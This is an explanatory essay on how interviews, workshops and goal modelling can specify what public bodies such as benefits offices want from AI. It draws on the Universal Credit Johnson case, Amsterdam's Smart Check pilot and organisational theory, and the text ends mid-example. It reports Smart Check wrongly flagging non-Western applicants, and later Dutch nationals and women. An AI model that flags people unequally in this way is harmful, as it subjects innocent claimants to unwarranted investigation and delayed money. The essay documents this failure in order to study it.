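# How Far Interviews and Workshops Can Specify What Public Institutions Want from AI

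## What does it mean to specify what a public institution wants from an AI system?

Benefits offices, tax authorities and other public institutions use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, draft letters and pick out cases for inspection. Before such a system can run, someone has to say what it is for, what counts as a good result and what it must never do. In software development, this work is part of requirements engineering, which covers finding, analysing, writing down and checking requirements.

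A *requirement* is a condition that a system must meet before people will accept or use it, whether or not anyone has written it down. An *objective* is what the institution wants the system to achieve, including the trade-offs between competing aims. A *specification* is a written statement of what the system must do, precise enough to build from and test against. *Elicitation* means finding out requirements and objectives from people, documents and observed practice. Practitioners prefer the word to "gathering" because asking people what they want seldom produces a complete list. A *stakeholder* is anyone who commissions, uses, oversees or is affected by the system.

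Three more terms describe possible sources of knowledge about an institution's aims. A *stated preference* is what a person or institution says it wants. A *revealed preference* is what its choices imply it wants, given assumptions about its beliefs and constraints. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that guides what people do but that they have not stated or cannot state.

### How a specification relates to a requirement

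Much of the theory rests on a relation that the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). They separate the machine, the computer system that someone will build, from the environment, the part of the world in which the machine will operate. A requirement concerns the environment: a benefits agency wants the right families to have the right money. A specification concerns only the boundary between the two, meaning the inputs the machine can receive and the outputs it can produce. Domain assumptions connect them. These are facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. With D for the assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the relation is

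D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions are true and the machine meets the specification, then the requirement must be satisfied, and this follows without any further knowledge of the world.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, works through the case of a lift. The requirement is that the car should rise to the floor where someone pressed the button. The machine cannot observe the car's position directly and can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. The specification therefore relies on assumptions, including that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the machine cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car halts a quarter of an inch short of the floor. If wear and tear let the car coast 20 inches, the same faultless program would leave it about a foot too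 high. Something similar may have happened to an Airbus A320 that landed in the rain at Warsaw. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, traces the incident to a possible hidden assumption in the braking logic, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. This assumption fails when a film of water keeps the wheels of a moving plane from turning.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, divides the checking of a system along the same lines. In verification, engineers check that the program satisfies the specification, and that the specification satisfies the stated requirements if the stated assumptions hold. In validation, they check whether they have discovered all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the domain. Engineers can do much of verification with testing and logic, but validation depends on what people know and are willing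 to say. Interviews and workshops are largely attempts at validation.

### A specification met and a requirement missed

Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, had a fault of this kind. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates each award for a monthly assessment period that starts on the date of the claim. It bases the award on the earnings a claimant receives in that period, which for many employees it gets automatically from payroll reports to the tax authority. The rule is precise, and a computer can apply it to millions of claims. But for someone on a monthly salary, it gives a sensible result only if one month's pay arrives in each period.

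For Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, that assumption was false. Her period ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next, and her employer paid her on the last working day. When the month ended on a weekend or a bank holiday, her pay came early, so the computer could count two salaries in one period and none in the next. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) records that Claire Woods, one of three other claimants, received £64.91 for a period with two salaries and £1,281.19 for a period with none. Claimants with children also lost money overall, because they may keep a set amount of earnings, the work allowance, before their award starts to fall, and they cannot use it in a period without a salary. The judgment puts the lost allowance at £192 per period in 2018, and a claimant with Johnson's dates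 would have gone without it in four periods that year.

The software had done what the regulations prescribed. The appeal judges overturned the lower court's reading of the rule and held that it meant counting money in the period when it was received. The government's barrister accepted that the result was arbitrary for these claimants and had no policy reason behind it. In October 2020 the department responded with new regulations. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*, these would let it move a salary payment to a different period.

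The parties disputed what the requirement had been. The department argued that claimants had lost nothing, since they received as much work allowance as the system was designed to give them. If that were right, the specification would define the requirement, and no benefits system could fail to serve its purpose. Lady Justice Rose rejected the argument. She inferred the purpose from the regulations, which linked the allowance to monthly household costs, and those costs stay the same when a month ends on a Saturday.

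### A benefits office and its model

Imagine a city benefits office that handles 10,000 applications a year. Its officers cannot check every one closely, so the director asks for a model that chooses which applications an officer should check for errors. The request leaves at least five decisions open, and officers, managers and claimants may well disagree about them:

- What counts as an error?
- Whose errors matter?
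- How does delay to honest claimants weigh against errors caught?
- Who may overrule the model?
- What result would justify stopping it?

The office is invented, but Amsterdam tried something similar. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to flag some for investigation, and it piloted the model in 2023. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project in detail.

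An error might be a lie about savings, a misread question or a missing bank statement. An investigation in Amsterdam could end in a rejection, a request to correct the paperwork or a smaller award, so people with "incorrect" applications were in very different positions. The definition of an error also affects how many applications the model should flag. An advisory council that included benefit recipients put fraud at around 3% of applications. At that rate, the invented office would receive about 300 fraudulent applications a year. The set of applications with any correctable slip would be different and probably much larger.

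The director has also not said who makes the errors or who loses by them. Officers make mistakes too, and some people claim less than the law allows. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance and had not applied. Nor has the director said how mistaken suspicion should be distributed across groups. Amsterdam's officials chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly across demographic groups, which is one of dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible. The choice of groups also mattered. The city did not examine whether applicants had children, and the reporters later found that the model was more likely to flag parents wrongly.

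Checks can delay money that a household needs. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. If the invented office checked 1,000 applications and half were in order, 500 households would have waited unnecessarily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the other errors are, how long the wait lasts and how much the office thinks a week without money matters. The last of these is a judgement that no dataset contains. Amsterdam projected two benefits, €2.4 million saved a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection, with no obvious way to convert one into the other.

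The city was explicit about overruling the model. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry for Smart Check, describes the model as only advisory. One enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and an employee of a different department made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had let through, a permission that is easy to leave out of a specification.

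Amsterdam required the model in its pilot to treat applicants without bias and to detect fraud better and more fairly than caseworkers. It met neither criterion in a live test on nearly 1,600 applications. The project team still wanted about another 12 months to refine it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. The city could tell from its criteria that the model had failed, but the criteria didn't specify whether to stop or try again after a failure.

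### What AI adds

In conventional software, programmers tend to discover open questions while writing the program. A programmer cannot code "error" without a rule for what counts as one, so they must ask for a rule or make one up, and either way other people can read it afterwards. Jackson advises developers to start with a small set of terms whose instances people can recognise reliably, because everyday words are too ambiguous. "Payment" means different things to different speakers, and it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) summarises Zave and Jackson's view that once analysts have found suitable assumptions and a specification, the rest is largely a technical matter of implementation.

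Machine learning upsets that division of labour. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the relation to such systems and find that the specification is often incomplete, because the model learns its behaviour from data, and that the assumptions are often implicit or only partly understood. Their example is a simulated car that must brake for pedestrians. When they varied the scenes systematically, the car failed to brake properly in some that involved children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather, although nobody had written a rule that made it less safe for children.

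In a benefits office, past casework settles what the requirements leave undefined. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 earlier investigations, so in practice "error" meant what past investigators had recorded as one. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more fraud in that group. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality. The team reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at equal rates in tests, but in the live pilot the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women. Whatever the cause, a requirement that held on the test data failed on real applications. Bennaceur and colleagues expect such failures and treat them as information about requirements. Developers can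 respond by changing the system, restating the requirement, or specifying the conditions under which anyone may rely on it.

A learned model also weakens the guarantee an office can get. The model will be wrong some of the time, so the office can usually demand only that it be right in at least a set percentage of cases. Van Lamsweerde notes that demands of this form make it much more complicated to argue that a specification satisfies a requirement, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

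Staff steer large language models with written instructions, which can leave important terms undefined. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes these models' ability to recognise a task from the text they are given, often with a few examples. An office could write "flag applications with significant errors" and start using the model the same afternoon. A new clerk would probably ask what "significant" means, but the model can process all 10,000 applications without anyone having decided, so its interpretation becomes the office's policy.

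In the Universal Credit case, the department insisted on simple inputs because a computer would do the calculation, with no officer to make an evaluative judgement. A language model could plausibly work out that a salary paid on Thursday 31 May was for May and one paid on Friday 29 June was for June, so the department might not need an exact rule for every pattern of pay. It would still have to say which adjustments it wanted and find a way to check that the model was making them.

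### What is different about public institutions

A company can decide for itself, within the law, what it wants from a model, but a public body starts from a mandate that other people wrote. For example, Parliament left most definitions in Universal Credit to ministerial regulations, and judges could then examine what the regulations meant and whether the results were rational. In court, the claimants also relied on a statutory equality duty and the European Convention on Human Rights. An interview with the head of a benefits office can therefore establish what the head wants, but not whether the office may lawfully pursue it.

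People who depend on a public body usually cannot go elsewhere. Claire Woods hoped to become an occupational therapist and needed experience in the National Health Service, which paid its staff on the last working day of the month. That pay date would have made her benefit fluctuate, so she worked as a secretary at a livestock auction and as a waitress instead. A shop with a comparable fault would lose customers and might notice, but a benefits agency keeps its claimants and has to learn of the fault from complaints, advice workers or the courts.

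Public bodies also have to account for their systems to auditors and citizens, sometimes long afterwards. Amsterdam published Smart Check's aims and data sources, drew on a framework from the national audit office and assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It later released several versions of the model in response to a public records request. Reviewers have little use for an aim that a manager and a developer discussed but never wrote down, so a record of who decided what, and why, is also a requirement.

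The people entitled to set the aims also change. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, thought that questions such as what counts as bias were political and would not fit into a checkbox. If they are political, an election can change the answers. Officials can then amend a written rule, but a model trained on past casework still reflects the priorities of that casework. If the invented city elected a council that cared more about underpaid families than about fraud, a decade of fraud investigations would contain few examples of the families the council now wanted the model to find.

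## Does an institution have one set of aims to be found?

Much of the research on organisations gives reasons to doubt that an institution already has aims that good interview questions will bring out, although analysts usually assume it does. The staff of a benefits office, for example, may want different things from a new model, and may agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. An analyst can then interview all of them well, get honest answers, and still have no objective to write into a specification.

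### Coalitions with conflicting goals

Richard Cyert and James March wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963): "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." They were writing about companies, which they described as coalitions of managers, workers, shareholders and others who bargain over what the firm will do and never fully reconcile their demands. The firm keeps running because each department handles its own part of the problem and people settle for results that are good enough. Managers also attend to conflicting goals one at a time. For example, they may focus on keeping production smooth for a while, then on satisfying customers. Spare money and time, which Cyert and March call organisational slack, keep the contradictions from turning into open conflict.

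The invented benefits office could easily have the same habits. The finance manager tracks money lost to errors and the service manager tracks waiting times. While both meet their targets, nobody has to say how many days of waiting an avoided error is worth. The director asks about errors after a newspaper story about fraud, and about waiting times when a backlog builds up in winter. Two analysts who visited six months apart could correctly report different priorities.

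A model makes it harder to leave such questions undecided, because someone must set the score above which an officer checks an application. That score affects both how many errors the office catches and how many honest households wait. So when a director expects an analyst to uncover the office's answer, the analyst should often expect to find that the office hasn't decided. Coalitions can still settle the question through a bargain, which can go into a specification if someone writes it down.

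### Agreement without shared values

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy. By the textbook method, the administrator would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings. They would then decide how much of each value they would give up for more of another, and compare all possible policies on that basis. Lindblom thought a real administrator would more likely pick a fairly simple goal, such as level prices, compromise it to accommodate one or two others, and disregard most other values.

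Lack of time is only part of the reason. Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) uses the example of someone buying a car. The buyer compares cars without first settling on a mixture of speed, status and good looks, and may notice only while comparing them that looks matter. Afterwards they would find it hard to describe their preferences except by pointing to the car they bought and the ones they rejected. Lindblom thought policy analysts were in much the same position. Many of them cannot say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment until they have particular policies in front of them.

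This way of choosing also helps people who disagree. Members of a committee can all support a sales tax for quite different reasons. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of the 1959 article, explains that a good policy is conventionally one that is the best means to the desired ends, whereas for Lindblom it is typically enough that analysts agree on it. Sunstein (1996) similarly argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* that people who disagree sharply about basic values can live under common law largely because they can reach "incompletely theorized agreements" on particular cases.

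Suppose the director of the benefits office proposes that officers check the 600 applications with the highest scores, finish each check within five working days, and also check 100 applications chosen at random. The finance manager accepts because the model should find the most costly errors, and the service manager accepts because of the deadline. The legal adviser likes the random checks because they would help show whether the model misses errors in some groups. They might not have reached this agreement if an analyst had insisted on a ranked list of values first.

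But the three have agreed only on the package. If illness leaves too few officers, their agreement doesn't settle whether the office should miss the deadline or drop the random checks, because their reasons favor different choices. Lindblom's officials could meet again and make another small adjustment, but a model may process thousands of applications before the next meeting.

Lindblom accepted that officials would neglect important values, and relied on other people to defend them. In his example, a president plans new highways for defence, traffic and economic development. Toll-road authorities then object in Congress, and years later churchmen act after seeing too many people out driving on Sundays. This works only if the people who lose out notice and can make someone listen. Danielle Johnson and the other Universal Credit claimants had to go to court. *Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment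 of Lindblom's essay, concludes that his critique of the textbook method has held up well, but that the strategy he recommended has almost disappeared as a coherent whole. Parts of it thrive in many applied fields, often alongside optimisation, a rule for choosing that comes from the textbook method. An office that compared three candidate models and bought the one with the highest score would be combining part of Lindblom's strategy with optimisation, and would still have to decide what to score.

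### Discretion at the front line

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public in person make much of public policy. Their work calls for judgement about individuals, their managers cannot watch most of it, and they usually have more cases than they have time for, so they ration their attention and invent routines. In Lipsky's account, these routines and the workers' decisions together effectively become the policy.

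In the benefits office, one officer might telephone a claimant whose bank statement is missing, while a colleague opens an investigation. Written guidance may permit both. The office would then have two working definitions of "error", and the director might be unaware of either. If developers trained a model on both officers' files, it could learn a mixture of the two that neither officer would defend.

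Still, a routine doesn't necessarily reflect an aim. Lipsky argues that many routines are responses to a shortage of time. An officer who skims long applications when short of time probably doesn't believe they deserve less care. An analyst observing the officer therefore has to ask what the officer would do with half the caseload.

### How much ambiguity researchers have measured

Scholars complained about the vague goals of public bodies for decades before many of them tried to measure the vagueness. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey did so in *Goal Ambiguity in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2005). They define goal ambiguity as the leeway that a goal or set of goals leaves for interpretation. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, used their data in a study of 115 federal agencies and describes three of their measures:

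| Type of ambiguity | What remains open | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | What staff should do to carry out the mission | Pages of rules the agency issued, divided by pages of statute it administers |
| Evaluative | How to tell whether the agency is making progress | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or that track workload instead of results |
| Priority | Which goals come first | Number of long-term goals and annual targets, combined into one score |

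Agencies that relied more on government funding and less on fees and sales had higher ambiguity of all three types. Older agencies had more goals and targets but fewer pages of rules per page of statute. One explanation is that politicians keep giving an agency new tasks while everyone involved gradually learns to define the old ones. Lee found that agencies receiving more attention from Congress, the president and the media had higher evaluative and priority ambiguity.

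In a second study, Chun and Rainey compared the scores with federal employees' answers to a 2000 survey. In agencies with more directive and evaluative ambiguity, employees' answers indicated less effective management, weaker customer service, lower productivity and poorer work. The study controlled for many other variables, but it cannot rule out that badly run agencies find it harder to define their results.

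These measures are rather indirect. An agency with twenty goals in a strict order of importance would score as more ambiguous than one with two goals in open conflict. The page count has a similar weakness. Agencies that faced competing demands from more interest groups had lower directive scores, and Lee reports, as one explanation, that officials may prefer not to clarify a vague statute because uncertainty gives them more power. A low score could therefore mean either that the law is precise or that officials have not clarified a vague one.

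Managers report less confusion about their goals than this literature might suggest. In *Connecting the Dots in Public Management*, Pandey and Wright (2006) surveyed managers in American state agencies that run welfare, Medicaid and child welfare programmes, which makes their study unusually relevant to a benefits office. The 274 who replied rated the ambiguity of their organisation's goals at 6.11 on average, on a scale from 3 to 12 with a midpoint of 7.5. Earlier surveys had not shown that public managers face more ambiguity than private ones. But the ratings measure how clear the goals seemed to each manager, not whether managers in the same agency had the same goals in mind.

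Some vagueness is also useful. According to research cited by Pandey and Wright, legislators write abstract policies because these make compromise easier and let people with different interests each see something in them for themselves. An analyst who presses for a precise objective may restart a dispute that the vague wording had settled.

### Three sincere interviews and no ranking

Even perfectly clear individual aims may not add up to a group aim. Suppose an analyst asks three managers in the benefits office to rank accuracy, speed and equal treatment, and all three answer sincerely:

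| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Accuracy | Speed | Equal treatment |
| Service | Speed | Equal treatment | Accuracy |
| Legal | Equal treatment | Accuracy | Speed |

The analyst now compares the aims in pairs. Finance and legal prefer accuracy to speed, finance and service prefer speed to equal treatment, and service and legal prefer equal treatment to accuracy. Whichever aim the analyst puts at the top, a majority of 2 to 1 prefers another. This is a majority cycle, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Awarding two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help, because each aim gets three points.

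A workshop can hide the cycle if participants vote on two aims and then compare the winner with the third. If the first vote is between accuracy and speed, accuracy wins and then loses to equal treatment. If the first vote is between speed and equal treatment, the final winner is accuracy. If it is between equal treatment and accuracy, the final winner is speed. The facilitator would therefore choose the office's objective by choosing the order of the votes, perhaps without noticing.

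If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three aims at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. Colleagues don't pick at random, and many groups will have a clear majority view. But the proportion rises with the number of aims, and a real system usually has more than three.

The question in these interviews was also crude, because "Accuracy or speed?" doesn't specify how much accuracy or how many days. The finance manager might happily miss a few more errors to save every claimant a week. An analyst would learn more by asking about amounts, or about complete options like the director's package. But people can rank three packages in a cycle, just as they can rank three aims.

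### Groups whose procedures settle their aims

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit know these problems well, but in *Group Agency* (2011) they argue that a group can still form its own beliefs and goals, and act on them consistently, if it has suitable procedures for turning its members' judgements into a joint position.

The procedure can change the outcome. Suppose the benefits office penalises a claimant only if an error was large and the claimant could have avoided it. One officer thinks both conditions hold, another thinks the error was large but unavoidable, and a third thinks it was avoidable but small. If the officers voted on each condition and applied the rule, they would penalise the claimant, because two of the three think the error was large and two think it was avoidable, but they would reject the penalty two to one if they voted on it directly.

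Under the first procedure, the office takes a position that most of its officers reject. However frank the officers were in interviews, an analyst could not have worked out that position without also asking how they combine their views. This is a good answer to the claim that groups have no goals, at least for courts, cabinets and boards with settled ways of deciding. It helps less with a new model. The office has procedures for deciding claims, but it may never have had one for deciding how much delay to accept to avoid an error, and someone still has to choose which procedure to use.

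### Aims that people form by deliberating

Interviews record people's opinions separately, but people who discuss a question together sometimes change their minds. A workshop might therefore produce an aim that nobody held beforehand. Early theorists of deliberative democracy hoped for full agreement. Joshua Cohen argued that an outcome is legitimate only if free and equal people could have agreed to it after reasoning about it. Critics found this too demanding for societies with many different values. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) look for a more modest agreement, in which people accept that the disputed values and options are reasonable but still disagree about which to choose.

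Modest agreement can be enough to remove a majority cycle. List's *Two concepts of agreement* (2002) separates agreement on substance from agreement at a "meta-level", and discusses how each may resolve such a cycle. At the meta-level, people might share a view of what the choice is about, such as by all placing the options on the same line from cautious to bold and each preferring options closer to their own position. With three options, nobody would then rank the middle one last, but in the benefits office every aim is someone's last choice. If discussion persuaded the legal adviser to move speed from third place to second, speed would beat each of the other two aims by 2 to 1, although the three managers would still have different favourites.

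There is some evidence that discussion has this effect. In 2013 List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean published an analysis of deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens give their views before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. After deliberating, the participants' rankings were closer to fitting a single line, especially on issues that had received little public attention. The managers of a benefits office have argued about speed and accuracy for years, and their jobs reward different answers, so a day's workshop may well move them less.

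If a workshop produces agreement, the analyst has helped to create an aim, and a different group of participants might have created another. The aim may also not last. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) describes how the apparent consensus behind American public planning weakened as people became more aware of how much their values differed. People concerned about equity began to challenge tests of efficiency that had once seemed adequate.

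### Mandate and authority

Another objection is that a public body's staff have no authority to choose its aims. Legislators set its mandate, and office-holders who answer to the public decide what the mandate leaves open. Disagreement between the legal adviser and the finance manager changes neither the mandate nor those decisions. Lee notes that American agencies typically find their tasks and programme goals in statutes, and the judges in the Universal Credit case looked for the purpose of the work allowance in the regulations.

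British courts have applied the same idea to ministers. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers complained about the prices a milk marketing board paid them, and the minister refused to refer the complaint to a committee of investigation. An Act of Parliament gave him the power to refer complaints, and he thought he could use it as he liked. The House of Lords held that he had to use it to promote the Act's policy and objects, which were for the courts to determine. The committee then investigated and supported the farmers, but the minister declined to act on its report, a decision the law still left to him.

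A mandate is seldom detailed enough to specify a model. Lindblom pointed out that elections do not supply the missing detail. People who vote for a candidate may oppose some of the candidate's policies, campaigns never mention most of the choices a government makes, and citizens disagree about how much weight to give a minority with strong feelings. Two voters may also both want lower taxes, one as an end in itself and the other only as a way to create jobs.

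It can also be hard to tell who has authority over an institution. Pandey and Wright describe state welfare agencies whose legislature and governor control budgets and structure, while courts and some federal agencies interpret and enforce the rules. They expected an agency's goals to be more ambiguous where powerful outsiders had more influence, but found this only for state politicians. Goals were clearer where federal politicians had more influence, and courts and regulators made no significant difference. They suggest that authority may make an agency's goals ambiguous mainly when those who hold it disagree. Outside influence explained only 9% of the variation in goal ambiguity.

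An interviewer can easily confuse what members of an organisation want, what its mandate requires and who has the authority to decide. An analyst who interviewed only Amsterdam's Smart Check team would have correctly recorded that the team wanted to keep refining the model, but the official who ended the pilot had the authority to decide.

The same confusion may lie behind the three rankings in the benefits office. The legal adviser put equal treatment first. If that was a personal preference, it counts as one opinion among three. If the adviser meant that the law forbids the office to treat some groups worse than others, the office would have to comply even if most managers ranked equal treatment lower, and could choose between accuracy and speed only within that limit. Accuracy would win that choice by 2 to 1, but the director could still choose speed if the city has given the director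 this decision. The service manager might also point out that the law sets a deadline for paying claims, which would narrow the choice further. The analyst should ask each manager whether they are describing a preference, a legal duty or a decision already made, and ask to see the document that establishes any duty or decision.

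## How do interviews, workshops and related techniques draw out aims?

An analyst who asks a manager whether "equal treatment" is a preference or a legal duty is doing elicitation. Interviews are the most traditional technique, but Zowghi and Coulin, in *Requirements Elicitation*, a survey of the field, put the number of techniques and approaches in the hundreds. They recommend using several on any project because each tends to miss something. Some analysts, however, use a technique simply because it is their favourite or the only one they know.

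### Structured and open interviews

In a structured interview, the analyst asks each person the same prepared questions. The answers are easy to compare, but the analyst has to know beforehand what is worth asking. An open interview is more like a conversation. The analyst might begin with "What happens when an application arrives?" and base the next questions on the answer. This suits someone who doesn't yet know the work, though Zowghi and Coulin warn that such interviews often cover some topics in too much detail and neglect others. In a semi-structured interview, the analyst works from a list of topics but can ask follow-up questions.

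People often describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do. *Making the most of stakeholder interviews* suggests that they may not want to admit to unofficial methods, or may think of the task in terms of the rule even though they never follow it. The guide recommends asking for "war stories" about unusual or difficult cases. For example, an officer who says that a missing bank statement always leads to a letter may then remember that last week she telephoned instead.

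Interviewers also ask leading questions, let ambiguous answers pass and run out of time. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, tested whether software could help. They compared 43 interviews in which graduate students asked regular users of consumer apps what they wanted. In 21, untrained interviewers had an AI tool that wrote the questions, tracked which topics had come up and suggested follow-ups. In the other 22, the interviewers had instead had an hour's class and two training videos. Those with the tool asked about three times as many follow-up questions per topic (3.43 against 1.15) but covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5). The study's design does not separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, and the researchers measured how detailed the requirements were, not whether they were the right ones.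 The tool also left out topics that the interviewer had marked as unfamiliar, which would be a poor rule in a benefits office because an analyst there needs to ask about those topics.

### Asking "why" and "how"

Laddering is a way of moving between a vague aim and the details beneath it. The analyst asks why something the person has said matters, then asks the same about each answer, until the person reaches something they want for its own sake or an obligation they cannot change. Asking "how?" leads back down to particular actions. The analyst arranges the answers in a tree. Rugg, Eva and colleagues (2002), in *Eliciting information about organizational culture via laddering*, consider the technique particularly suitable for finding out about goals and getting explanations.

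Repeatedly asking "why?" assumes that what people know forms a hierarchy, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, a finance manager may want accurate payments to protect the budget, and want to protect the budget to pay for the officers who keep payments accurate. People may also make up a reason when asked "why?" for the fifth time, so the analyst should check the highest-level aims against real decisions.

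### Going back over one hard case

Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, who had to act within minutes and rarely reported comparing options. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe how it works:

1. The analyst and the expert choose a real incident, preferably from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed.
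2. The expert tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point.
4. The analyst goes back through the timeline and asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, which other actions were possible and why they rejected them.
5. The analyst asks about things that didn't happen, such as what would have followed if the expert had done nothing, or where a novice would have gone wrong.

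In a benefits office, the incident might be an application that looked fraudulent but turned out to be honest. Questions about goals are especially useful for a specification, because an expert's goal can change halfway through a case. A fire commander might start by trying to put out a fire and then realise that the only sensible goal is to get the residents out.

Klein and MacGregor found the cues behind fast decisions particularly hard to recover, because experts recognise a situation without being fully aware of what they are responding to. Another weakness is that the incidents chosen are memorable, and therefore unusual, whereas an office that handles 10,000 applications a year also needs to know what it wants in routine cases.

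### Watching the work and reading the files

Analysts can also sit beside officers and watch them work. Goguen and Linde argue in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* that studying real workplace interactions can bring out tacit knowledge. An observer might notice that officers keep a private list of landlords whose letters they don't trust, which nobody would have mentioned in an interview. In a more active version, called apprenticing, the analyst learns to do the job under an experienced officer.

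Observation is expensive, and people tend to work differently when they know someone is watching. It also shows what they do but not why. Analysts sometimes ask officers to think aloud as they work, but few people normally work that way, and officers leave out small steps they take for granted.

Document analysis is cheaper than interviews or workshops. The analyst collects the relevant laws, manuals, forms, complaints and records of the existing system, then lists every duty, deadline and definition, with who issued each one and when. For a public body, this is often the only way to tell a legal duty from a habit. But manuals go out of date, and an old system may contain rules that nobody chose, which become requirements if the analyst copies them into the specification.

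### Workshops and scenarios

In a workshop, people who want different things have to respond to one another. In Joint Application Development (JAD), users, managers and developers meet under a specialist facilitator, with set steps and roles. They discuss the problem and possible solutions, and try to settle each issue in the meeting, which they can do quickly because everyone concerned is present. In brainstorming, participants produce as many ideas as they can and leave criticism for later.

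Zowghi and Coulin note that forceful people can dominate group sessions, and that such sessions work less well in highly political situations, where participants may not speak openly. Many public bodies are like this. Joint application development (JAD) also typically starts after someone has set the system's main goals. If the finance and service managers disagree about what the model is for, they may discuss its features in a session and not discover the disagreement until much later. The FBI held months of JAD sessions for a case-management system that it eventually abandoned.

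A scenario gives participants something concrete to discuss. The analyst describes one benefit claim from arrival to payment and asks at each step what else might happen. The form could arrive without a signature, or the claimant could move house. A misuse case is a scenario about someone who wants to cause harm or cheat, such as a claimant who divides savings among several accounts or an employee who looks up a former partner's file. Participants then say how the system should respond. They usually think of exceptions they have already met, so the method is weaker at finding new kinds of failure. Some analysts show participants a prototype, a partial working version of the system, instead of describing a scenario.

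### One interview with a benefits officer

Suppose an analyst interviews an officer in the benefits office about the model that will choose which applications to check. The officer says the model should "catch errors".

The analyst asks why that matters to her. She explains that when the office pays a family too much, it asks for the money back months later, after the family has spent it. She wants to find those mistakes before they become debts. This aim is narrower than "catch errors" because it leaves out errors that don't affect the award. It also leaves out families who receive too little, so the analyst makes a note to ask about them.

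Next, the analyst asks what happens to a family's money during a check. The officer says nobody should wait more than five working days, because rent is due whether or not she has finished the check. This is a constraint on how the office may pursue the aim.

The analyst then borrows from the critical decision method and asks the officer about a recent flawed application that she deliberately let through. The officer remembers a woman who had left a violent partner without taking her bank statements. The office's standard letter would have gone to the home where he still lived, so the officer telephoned the woman and accepted the application without the statements, although the manual contains no such exception.

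Finally, the analyst asks the officer who would object if everyone worked as she does. The officer says the investigations department would. She telephones claimants first because most problems turn out to be missing papers. The investigators want to see a suspicious case before anyone contacts the claimant, since a call gives a dishonest person time to prepare. The two departments have argued about this for years, and the officer has no power to settle it.

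### From a transcript to a goal model

The analyst now codes the transcript by labeling each passage that expresses an aim, a limit, an exception or a disagreement. After coding the other interviews, the analyst merges statements that mean the same thing and records who said each one and where.

Merging goals takes care because goals that sound alike, such as "prevent debts" and "reduce overpayments", can differ. The office could get rid of debts by writing them off and still overpay as often as before. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, had a similar problem when they automated these steps with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They used transcripts of students interviewing one another about websites and apps. The program extracted goals from each transcript ten times, because its output varied, then grouped similar goals and kept one from each group at random.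 About 80% of the groups contained a single goal in different words. One of the others combined 13 statements about email, from searching to deleting unwanted messages, and the program would have kept only one.

The program linked goals to the right passages with 98.7% accuracy, but matched only 62.0% of the goals that people had found in the same transcripts. Sharfuddin and Breaux also note that interviewers often introduce requirements themselves by asking about a feature that the interviewee then agrees to. A good record therefore shows who mentioned an idea first.

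A goal model arranges the results. In KAOS, a widely used method, each goal describes something to achieve, maintain or avoid. The analyst splits it into sub-goals that are all necessary (AND) or that are alternatives (OR), and then looks for obstacles, meaning conditions that would prevent it. The officer's interview might produce this fragment:

- Achieve: the office finds an overpayment before it becomes a debt (officer, first answer)
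  - AND: the model flags applications likely to lead to an overpayment
  - AND: staff settle each flagged case by one of two routes
    - OR: an officer telephones the claimant first (officer, fourth answer)
    - OR: an investigator reviews the case before anyone contacts the claimant (officer's account of the investigators' view, unconfirmed)
    - Conflict: open
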